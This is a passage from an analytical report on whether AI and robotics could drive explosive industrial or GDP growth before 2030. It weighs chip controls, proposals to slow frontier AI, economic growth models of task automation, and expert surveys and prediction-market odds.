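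China has little computing power to fall back on. Only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has gone there. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The controls could therefore delay capable AI in China by a year or more, which would matter a great deal before 2030.

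Chip export controls would do much less to stop China from using such AI once it had the technology. A complex with 100,000 humanoids would do the work of about 400,000 people. At Binder's figure of 130 workers per eight-chip server, it would need about 25,000 AI chips. In 2025, China registered 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, and any three of them would be enough. If the AI needed 100 times as much computing, the complex would need 2.5 million chips, and the controls might be decisive.

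China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already affected batteries, battery components and minerals for power electronics. These restrictions work much faster than chip controls because factories keep only small stocks of cheap parts. China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them in April 2025, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May. An American robot complex would probably need Chinese magnets and be just as vulnerable. New mines and magnet plants would take years to build, but the two governments could reach a deal within weeks.

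War can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling, until this year's conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz. Chip makers kept working by using stocks and other suppliers, which is some evidence that they can withstand a single shortage. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be far worse, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

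### Proposals to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter asked for the ability to slow this research but did not call for an immediate pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and let outsiders test their models, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

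The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI is improving. If a developer needs c months to build each much stronger model and has to wait w months before using it, progress continues at

c / (c + w)

of its previous pace. With six months per model, a wait of two to three months cuts the pace to between 67% and 75%. If AI had sped up research so much that each model took only a month, the wait would cut it to between 25% and 33%. So the rule would do little now and a lot during an intelligence explosion. The formula somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

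If AI needed three more of these jumps before it could run an industrial complex, the rule would add six to nine months. A developer that would otherwise have reached that point at the end of 2027 would have 15 to 18 months left before 2030 instead of 24. A complex might still be possible, but only if someone had started building it beforehand. The power to block training could cause a much longer delay, especially after a frightening accident.

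None of this is law yet. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Legislation passed in 2028 might come too late to affect the first complex. A government could act sooner through executive orders or by pressing the few companies involved, which is easier than policing thousands of factories.

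### Whether rivalry makes restraint unstable

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects the work to move to wherever governments allow it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep the technology from every other country, and the profits from breaking the agreement would keep growing.

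The data-centre boom supports the first part of this argument. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Bans in a few towns haven't visibly slowed the sector as a whole.

The argument is weaker for countries, at least for now. Very few have the chips to develop frontier AI, and the United States has most of those chips. If Washington slowed its companies in 2027, China would need time to catch up, and no third country could quickly take their place.

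A short delay also sets a country back much less than permanent restraint would. With a one-year doubling time, a country that waited 60 to 90 days while its rival kept growing would end up with 11–16% less automated industry than if it hadn't waited. A two-year wait would leave it with only a quarter as much. Rivalry therefore gives governments a strong reason to reject long bans but only a modest reason to reject Amodei's wait, though the latter is stronger if they think a small lead in AI would be decisive.

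Davidson and MacAskill discussed a related worry on Forethought's podcast, that authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion and could win it even after losing the race to AGI. This is plausible because such a government can ignore local objections, move workers and hold down consumption, and China can already build factories much faster than most Western countries. AI might also make central planning work better. One listener objected that AI could do the calculations that prices now do, but would still struggle to find out what people want. That problem matters less in the first few years of an explosion, when a planner would mostly want more machines and power stations.

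China's leaders, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and companies have recently cancelled many projects. The government could order a boom, but it could also decide against one, and an authoritarian leader may be especially wary of a technology that could threaten his control. China does seem to have an advantage in construction, but this would lead to an industrial explosion before 2030 only if the country also had AI capable of running one by about 2028, which American chip controls make less likely.

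### Which limits matter most before 2030

A government decision to slow frontier AI could matter more for the start threshold than any shortage of equipment. One complex might need a gigawatt or two, and a rich company could buy turbines and grid connections that data-centre developers have already reserved. If a government blocked training for a year, the company couldn't recover the lost time by spending more.

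Equipment is the larger problem for the output threshold. Raising American electricity output by 40% in a year would take roughly 190 GW of additional power running around the clock. The IEA expects private gas plants to supply data centres with only 15–27 GW in total by 2030. Even if a government waived every permit, turbine and transformer makers would have to expand their factories many times over before they could supply enough equipment.

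## Growth models and the tasks that resist automation

Even with enough turbines and electrical transformers, an industrial explosion needs machines that can replace nearly all human labour. Economists' models of how AI will affect growth differ by a factor of ten or more. Some give growth of 30% a year, while others give 2–3% for decades. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how many tasks will still need people and how quickly machines will take over the rest. Even the fast models give little reason to expect explosive growth before 2030, though few of the slow ones rule it out forever.

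### Growth when workers can be built

The standard production function gives slow growth because nobody can manufacture workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count AI systems as workers too, so that output is

Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.7,

where L includes both people and AI. Suppose a society saves a share s of its output. It spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and the rest on other capital. Once everything grows at the same rate g, and if little capital wears out,

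L = s·f·Y / (c·g) and K = s·(1 − f)·Y / g.

Putting these into the production function cancels Y and leaves

g = s·A·f^0.7·(1 − f)^0.3 / c^0.7.

Growth is fastest when f is 0.7. With American figures for capital and labour, Erdil and Besiroglu's result is equivalent to

g ≈ 0.3·s·(150,000 / c)^0.7.

The estimated cost of enough computing to replace one worker is about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain. At that cost, saving 20% of output would give growth of 30% a year. The estimate leaves out robots, so this table adds them in several ways.

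| Cost of replacing one worker | What it includes | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10,800 | Binder's figures for computing and a $30,000 robot that replaces four people | 16% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's computing estimate alone | 20% |
| $40,000 | The same computing, plus a $100,000 robot that replaces four people | 40% |
| $115,000 | The same computing, plus a $100,000 robot that replaces one person | 83% |
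| $150,000 | Ten times as much computing and no robot | 100% |

The United States invests about 18% of its GDP and China about 40%, so a real economy could reach the saving rates in the first three rows. But chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If capital lost 30% of its value a year, the saving needed in the second row would double to 40%. The formula also assumes that the economy has already built its AI workers, which can take several years, as Damon Binder shows with an input-output model.

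Natural resources would slow growth less than most people expect. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy in which land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income. If technology improves at a steady rate, output eventually grows at that rate divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can make more of. Today that share is about two-thirds, because it includes labour. With full automation, it would fall to 5%, and growth would eventually rise about 13-fold, from 2% a year to about 27%, for example.

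Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone may not be. This finding is relevant to forecasts based on AI research, such as those of the AI Futures Project. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would speed up invention, but dramatic growth also needs machines that can build more machines.

Before he worked on Forethought's estimate, Tom Davidson made a historical case for explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He notes that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes this acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began having fewer children.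 AI workers could restore it, because a richer society could build more of them.

The long-run data give good reason not to treat 2% growth as fixed, but they are a poor guide to dates. One curve that fits them has world output becoming infinite by 2047, which mostly shows the danger of extrapolating it. Davidson concluded only that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even.

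Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, more computing and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. It also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding capital quickly. Users can change the assumptions and see how the results respond, so *GATE* is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting when an industrial explosion would begin.

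### Why the last tasks can limit everything

All the fast results depend on machines replacing workers almost completely. If some essential tasks still need people, they can hold back the rest, as a missing part can stop a car factory. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links, and usually describe them with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (Σ aᵢ·yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and aᵢ is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like four wheels for each car. If σ is anywhere below 1, an unlimited amount of some tasks still gives a limited total.

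Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, with a twentieth of the workforce doing each one. Machines then learn to do an unlimited amount of 19 of them. If workers can't change jobs, the people doing the last task produce no more than before, and total output rises by a factor of

20^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give this formula for automating 95% of tasks. If everyone moves to the last task instead, people do 20 times as much of it, and total output rises by a factor of

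20^(1/(1−σ)).

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, rewritten in terms of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the last 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

In every row, the answer changes by a factor of 20 depending on whether workers move, and a modest change in σ can matter as much. Nobody has measured σ well for the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks.

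Whether an industrial explosion happens before 2030 depends more on the first doubling of output than on the eventual limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and machines double the output of 95% of tasks, total output rises by 85% even if nobody changes jobs, so the remaining 5% is only a minor bottleneck at first. But if machines can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited output of that half raises the total by just 35% unless workers move to the other half.

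This may be closer to the situation in the next few years, because AI is better at cognitive work than at physical work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP. Making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a journal article by Charles Jones. If all displaced office workers then took manual jobs and doubled the amount of manual work, the gain would be 48% with σ at 0.3. Spread over three years, that is 14% a year, about half of what the GDP threshold requires. Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed labour is much larger because AI also makes manual workers more productive.

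### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks. By their measure, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year. Machines also improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their respective tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

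Their model then simulates the future, with new ideas improving machines and improved machines helping to produce ideas. It also lets workers move to the remaining tasks, so the slow growth it produces doesn't depend on people being stuck in their jobs.

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

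*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May (Jones, 2026), gives newer figures of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13% for the faster case. Even with these figures, growth in 2030 would still be only about a quarter of the GDP threshold.

A simplified version of the model shows why growth takes so long to explode. If growth speeds up as output rises, with a strength of Φ, then after t years the growth rate g satisfies

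1/g = 1/g₀ − (Φ − 1)·t,

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. In the computer-industry case, Φ is 2.06. Starting from 4.2%, growth takes 19 years to reach 30%. To get there in three years, the economy would already have to be growing at about 15% a year. The full simulation is slower still.

The historical estimates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on σ, which their January draft set at 0.5 instead of 0.3, making the gain from automating all cognitive work 50%. Yet the near-term forecast changed little between drafts. In the slower case, accelerating growth raised income in 2060 by 19% in the January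 version and 13% in the March one.

A more serious objection is that AI may not follow the historical pattern. A combine harvester can only harvest crops, but a sufficiently general AI could also learn to spray-paint cars. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that general-purpose robots could remove the remaining human bottlenecks at the same time, after which σ would no longer limit growth through a shortage of labour. The data in Jones and Tonetti's study end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change.

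That is a convincing reason to expect the trend to break eventually. It is weaker evidence for a break by 2030, because Bayesian Investor also expects human-level robots around the end of the decade and thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on them. The recent factory trials suggest that control is still a problem too.

Some tasks may also remain human for economic reasons, even after AI becomes capable of learning them. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company has to pay to train or adapt AI for each task, however seldom it uses the result. That cost can be justified for welding the same joint a million times, but may not be for repairing an unusual machine. More general AI would weaken this effect because it would need less training for each new task.

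The need for training data can also slow automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models companies that collect this data by doing the work, so automation helps produce more automation. But the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks according to a power law. If it shrank in inverse proportion to time, each halving would take twice as long as the one before.

### Whether one task in twenty would matter

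Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. His figure matches the first row of the table above, where σ is zero, which is the least favourable assumption about substitution. However, he also assumes that everyone can do whatever work is left, which is the most favourable assumption about workers moving between tasks.

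The first doubling would require far fewer workers to move than that. People would have to do twice as much of the remaining work, which would take only one in 19 of the displaced workers, or roughly 8 million people in the American labour force of about 165 million.

Whether 8 million people could learn the work in time depends on what the work is. Moving boxes takes little training, but becoming an electrician normally takes four to five years. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of work that may stay human for decades. If σ is zero and the remaining tasks take 5% of today's work, but only 8% of workers can do them, output can grow to at most 1.6 times its current level (8/5). AI coaching might help people learn faster.

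The economy could also need more human work as it changes. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up nearly a fifth of output. If construction were the work machines couldn't do, growth would be limited to about fivefold instead of twentyfold. Fivefold growth would still be more than enough for 2029, so the time needed to train builders is a bigger concern than the eventual limit.

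Other human tasks would hardly affect factories. Jones and Tonetti mention kindergarten teaching and professional sport, neither of which a robot plant needs. Trammell and Korinek show that machines that copy themselves can drive rapid growth in physical capital even while consumer services still need people. In their example, capital grows by 50% a year and accounts for a third of the cost of producing what people consume, so consumption grows by only about 17% a year. A country could therefore meet the output threshold while human services kept its GDP growth well below 30%.

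Binder's argument is right about most of what happens after automation reaches 95%, provided that people can learn the remaining work. It is harder to estimate how soon machines could reach 95%. If the human share of tasks kept shrinking at the historical 1.7% a year, it would take about 175 years to fall to a twentieth of its current level. At the 4% a year with which Jones and Tonetti start their computer-industry simulation, it would take 75 years. Automation speeds up over time in their model, and general-purpose AI could automate tasks much faster, but reaching that level by the end of 2029 would require a rate of nearly 100% a year.

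### Acemoglu's estimate and the pace of organisations

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Binder puts the resulting gain in American GDP at about 1%.

Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably do by the saving on that work. If AI cut the cost of 5% of the economy's work by a fifth, for example, output would rise by about 1%. This method is sensible for a technology with limited uses, but the result depends almost entirely on how capable AI is. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, at least seven times his estimate.

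Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The criticism is fair, because AI has since taken over most of the coding at leading AI companies and the assumption has already failed. The estimate also doesn't cover AI that could run factories, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how fast an economy with such AI would grow.

Capable AI doesn't raise output until companies use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

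Earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades after their invention, once companies had changed how they worked, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Jones says electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Such delays greatly reduce annual growth. A 19% gain adds about 6% a year if spread over three years, but less than 1% a year if spread over twenty.

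AI may spread faster than those technologies did. Companies adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, and Binder expects hiring AGI to resemble hiring skilled workers more than installing a new kind of machine. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas saw early signs of AI productivity gains in American economic data by March 2026. But these signs mostly concern office software, which a company can start using in a day. A robot that works next to heavy machinery needs safety checks, maintenance and a redesigned production line.

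Slow adoption is a much weaker argument against the start threshold than against the other two. A single company could design a new complex around robots, with no old procedures to change and no employees to persuade. But for world growth to reach 30%, millions of existing companies in many countries would have to reorganise at once, or the new complexes would have to outgrow them.

### "Never" and "not by 2030"

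Erdil and Besiroglu judge whether each of nine objections to explosive growth would prevent it altogether. That test is much harder to meet than delaying it past 2029. The last column here shows whether six of the objections would meet the easier test.

| Objection | Would it prevent explosive growth? | Could it delay growth past 2029? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Yes, a ban of a year or two could be enough |
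| Land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough | Unlikely | Yes, mainly through waits for power equipment |
| AI automates tasks slowly | Unlikely | Yes, especially physical tasks |
| AI is too unreliable or misaligned to work alone | Unlikely | Yes, if factories need human supervisors |
| Research gets harder | Very unlikely | Only slightly, since the first doublings need few new ideas |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | No, though the GDP threshold might not register it |

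Three other objections to an industrial explosion are that people will prefer goods and services made by people, that past technologies didn't speed up growth, and that physical limits will stop it. Physical limits on the total size of the economy matter little before 2030, because output would have to grow many times over to reach them.

Regulation might delay an industrial explosion past 2030 even if it couldn't prevent one. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled both out. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that governments can't hold back a valuable technology for long. But a restriction imposed now that failed after five years would last beyond the end of 2029.

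Erdil and Besiroglu think that even a slow transition from AI's first large economic effects to full automation would take only 30 to 40 years. They also think that if machines took over a fixed number of tasks each year, growth would be modest at first and extremely fast near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. If they are right, an explosion is more likely eventually but less likely before 2030.

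They also warn against treating these objections as independent. Several depend on how badly the economy needs the tasks that AI can't do, so a low σ makes both unreliable AI and slow automation more serious.

Whether some tasks will always need people hardly affects the forecast for 2030. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures, in which machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Farboodi and colleagues also find that labour's share of tasks shrinks slowly, but that growth eventually explodes once companies can keep adding capital.

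Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's forecasts are much too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. If human-level robots arrive around the end of this decade, the next ten years would allow several rounds of factory building, but hardly any of it would happen before 2030.

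## What surveys and prediction markets say about growth by 2030

Most people who have made formal growth forecasts do not expect an industrial explosion before 2030. In the most detailed survey, both economists and AI experts expect the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and by less than 4% a year even if AI improves very quickly. The best available forecast puts the chance of American growth above 30% in any year before 2030 at about 3.5%, but it is more than a year old. All these forecasts concern GDP, so they are little use for judging whether the start threshold will be met, since one automated complex would barely change a country's output.

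### The Chicago Fed survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a survey of economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it.

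Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all five-day coding jobs, and robots can load a dishwasher as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast average annual growth in US real GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, overall and for each scenario. The table combines the two AI groups, as the study mostly does.

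| Group | Chance of rapid progress (average) | Growth forecast (median) | Growth if progress is rapid (median) | Growth with a 10% chance of being beaten if progress is rapid (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

The economists expect slightly faster growth than most official and private forecasters do. Eight of the nine other forecasts in the paper put growth at 1.9–2.1% for the same years.

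According to the paper's summary, growth would rise to "around 4%" if AI progress were rapid. That matches the experts' median for 2045–2049, but their figure for the years before 2030 is 3.5%. Five-year averages also hide some acceleration. If growth stayed at 2.4% from 2025 to 2027, it would have to reach about 4.7% in both 2028 and 2029 to average the economists' 3.3%. That would be a strong boom, but still less than a sixth of the 30% GDP threshold.

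Economists also expect AI to use 7.4% of American electricity in 2030 if progress is rapid, up from about 1% in 2024. That would add about one percentage point a year to growth in electricity use, whereas reaching the output threshold would take growth of about 40%. The forecast excludes robots and factories, but respondents who expected an industrial explosion would probably also have expected far more computing.

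### The chance of much faster growth

The relevant figure for the odds of an explosion is the probability people put on very high growth. Median forecasts can't settle those odds, because an event with a 5% chance hardly affects a median.

If the American economy grew 2.5% a year for four years and then 30% in 2029, its five-year average would be 7.5%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a 10% chance of average growth above 6.4%. Their chart appears to show a 1.5% chance of growth above 10%. If progress is rapid, the chance of beating 7.5% is therefore between 1.5% and 10%. Multiplying by the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress gives a 0.2–1.4% chance of both.

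Even that range is shaky, because the researchers didn't ask respondents about outcomes above their 90th percentile. They fitted a bell curve to each person's answers, which assigns very little probability to extreme outcomes. The results are also slightly inconsistent. AI experts seem to give a 3.5% chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid, which implies an overall chance of at least 0.6%, but the curves fitted to their overall forecasts give 0.0%.

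Some experts expect much faster growth than the typical respondent does. A quarter of the AI experts thought that if progress were rapid, there was at least a 10% chance that growth would average 9.8% or more. If all the extra growth came in 2029, that year's growth would be about 45%.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular expert panel some of the same questions. The panel's 51 computer scientists were the most optimistic about growth. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was 5.0%, with a 10% chance of at least 8.4%. Their median chance of rapid progress was 15%, so a typical member gave growth that high about a 1.5% chance. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the median in the main survey, but did not forecast faster growth if it happened.

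All of these people answered before METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. They might now think rapid progress is more likely. But even if economists were certain of it, their forecasts would imply less than a 10% chance of average growth above 7.5%.

The GDP threshold is even harder to meet because it requires 30% growth for the whole world. Forecasts for the United States alone should therefore overstate the chance of meeting it, unless China is much more likely to have an industrial explosion.

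### Why such capable AI would add so little growth

Economists' most common explanation was that new technology takes a long time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote.

The rapid scenario's wording supports them on growth before 2030. It describes AI at the end of 2030, a year after the growth forecast ends, so the most impressive abilities could arrive too late to affect growth in the forecast period. The instructions also said that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. An ability counted if a single system had it, as long as the system was reliable and its computing cost no more than a human professional's pay. The test didn't include the price of a robot.

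The scenario includes robots in advanced factories that can do "the full range of tasks requiring the highest levels of dexterity". That would satisfy conditions A and B for an industrial explosion, capable AI and control of machines. But a few such robots in a few factories wouldn't satisfy conditions C and D, which require companies to build enough machines and make output compound.

For 2045–2049, economists still expect growth of only 3.5% in the rapid scenario, and AI experts expect 5.3%. Timing can't explain these forecasts, because companies would have had at least 14 years to copy the robots that could do every factory job by 2030. Economists also expect 8% of the labour force to work in industry, mining and construction in 2050, down from about 13% today, which is hard to reconcile with such capable robots.

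Part of the explanation may be that respondents imagined weaker robots than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the study, reports that some economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth.

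Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports very different results from the survey. In its GATE model, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated around 50–70%. GATE counts tasks that AI has actually taken over, while the survey's scenario counts tasks it could take over. That difference justifies a large gap between the growth estimates in 2029, but a much smaller one in 2049.

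In the survey, disagreement about growth within a given scenario explained 16% of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would happen explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from individuals' own uncertainty. This suggests the opposite of what Cunningham (2025) argued in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become and much less about its economic effects. The comparison is imperfect, because two people could have imagined quite different robots in the same scenario. Still, better evidence of AI progress might not change economists' growth forecasts much.

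### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers and scores their accuracy. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet shows their collective estimate of the odds. This table lists the latest available forecasts, most of which are too old to treat as current opinion.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will US growth exceed 8.7% in any year before 2030? (Metaculus) | 20% | 149 | October 2024 |
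| Will US growth exceed 30% in any year before 2030? (Metaculus) | 3.5% | 67 | July 2025 |
| Will AI make a developed country grow more than 20% in a year by the end of 2030? (Manifold) | 26% | About 7 | August 2025 |
| Will world growth reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI? (Metaculus) | 59% | 166 | About December 2024 |
| How fast will the world economy grow five years after AGI? (Metaculus) | 9.4% a year | 32 | June 2025 |
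| How long is the gap between AGI and 25% world growth? (Metaculus) | 3.35 years | 69 | July 2026 |

Metaculus' *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* uses 8.7%, the growth rate of 1950, as the record. That is the record only since the Second World War, because the economy grew faster in several years of the 1930s and early 1940s, including by about 19% in 1942. A copy of the question on Manifold, under the same title, stood at 24% in April 2025 with 15 traders.

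A 20% chance of record growth is fairly close to the Chicago Fed survey's forecast, though it sounds far more optimistic. One year of 8.7% growth and four of 2.5% would average 3.7%, and the median economist in the survey gave a 10% chance of an average above 4.0%. A rebound from a deep recession could also produce a record year without any contribution from AI.

The 3.5% chance of growth above 30% comes from Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020). The median answer was 6.1%, about the growth rate in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. 2021 counts because the question opened in 2020, and forecasters evidently thought it might well remain the highest year. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of growth above 30% at 4.3%, so their estimate fell slightly while AI improved a great deal.

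Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* is easier to satisfy than its title suggests. Any highly developed country with more than two million people counts, and so does growth during 2030. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. An AI company could produce a similar jump by moving its patents to a small country. The market's 26% probability also reflects little more than the personal opinions of a few traders.

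Three Metaculus questions cover what would happen after AGI. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* has the same 30% threshold for GDP growth, but allows 15 years to reach it. Forecasters put the chance at 59%, which would be about 6% a year if it were the same each year. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027, the chance by the end of 2029 would then be 11%. The real chance in the first two years should be lower, because robots and factories take time to build.

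Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* has the only forecast here from 2026. It covers when world GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year, so a simple rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The title leaves unclear whether a positive answer means before or after AGI, but after is much more plausible. With a gap of 3.35 years, AGI would have had to arrive by late August 2026 for 25% growth to follow by the end of 2029. An explosion before 2030 would therefore need both early AGI and an unusually short gap.

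That forecast is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024). Its forecasters gave a median of 9.4% growth and less than a one-in-four chance of growth above 23.3%. The two forecasts would be closer if the average included slow growth in the first few years. They came from different small groups a year apart, so neither deserves much confidence on its own.

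### Why low odds on these sites are hard to interpret

Prediction market prices for unlikely events often stay too high because few people bother to correct them. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will US Real GDP accelerate dramatically over 2023-2026?* stood at 4% with 13 traders. A yes resolution required growth to average 5% over the four years. Growth had been below 3% a year for the first three, so it would have had to exceed 11% in 2026. The true chance was close to zero, and a forecast that gives growth above 30% a 3.5% chance might also be too high.

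Real money wouldn't necessarily fix this for distant events. Suppose that a market pays $1 in three years if an explosion doesn't happen, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A trader who is certain there will be no explosion should still pay no more than

1 / 1.04³ ≈ $0.89.

The market could then show an 11% chance of something everyone considered impossible. Some markets avoid this by paying interest on the money traders stake.

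Market prices can also understate the chance of an explosion, because winnings might be worth less if one happened. If an explosion made everyone twice as rich, an extra dollar might matter only half as much to the winner. A trader who thought the chance was 7% would then pay only about 3.6 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. If AI killed everyone or made money useless, the winnings would be worth nothing. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, but points for a correct forecast would also be a poor reward in those futures.

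The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either for these questions. A forecast of 3.5% is good evidence that the forecasters didn't think an explosion was likely, but it doesn't show whether they thought the chance was 1% or 6%.

### Odds and scenarios from researchers

Researchers who give odds for explosive growth tend to choose distant dates. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of it by 2100, an estimate that Karger and colleagues describe as depending on AI that can replace most human labour. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Converting either estimate into odds for 2029 requires guessing how the probability is spread over the years.

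Ege Erdil helped to build GATE, a model that can produce 30% growth within about ten years. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't predict average American growth of 30% over the next decade, because his own timelines are longer and the model might be wrong. His comment doesn't rule out a single year of 30% growth near the end of the decade, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's output as its author's forecast.

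Cunningham also lists 14 estimates, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI could add to growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points a year or less. The other two are 18 and 30 points, and both assume that AI eventually automates most or all work. Averaging the 14 would give a figure that almost none of the studies predicts.

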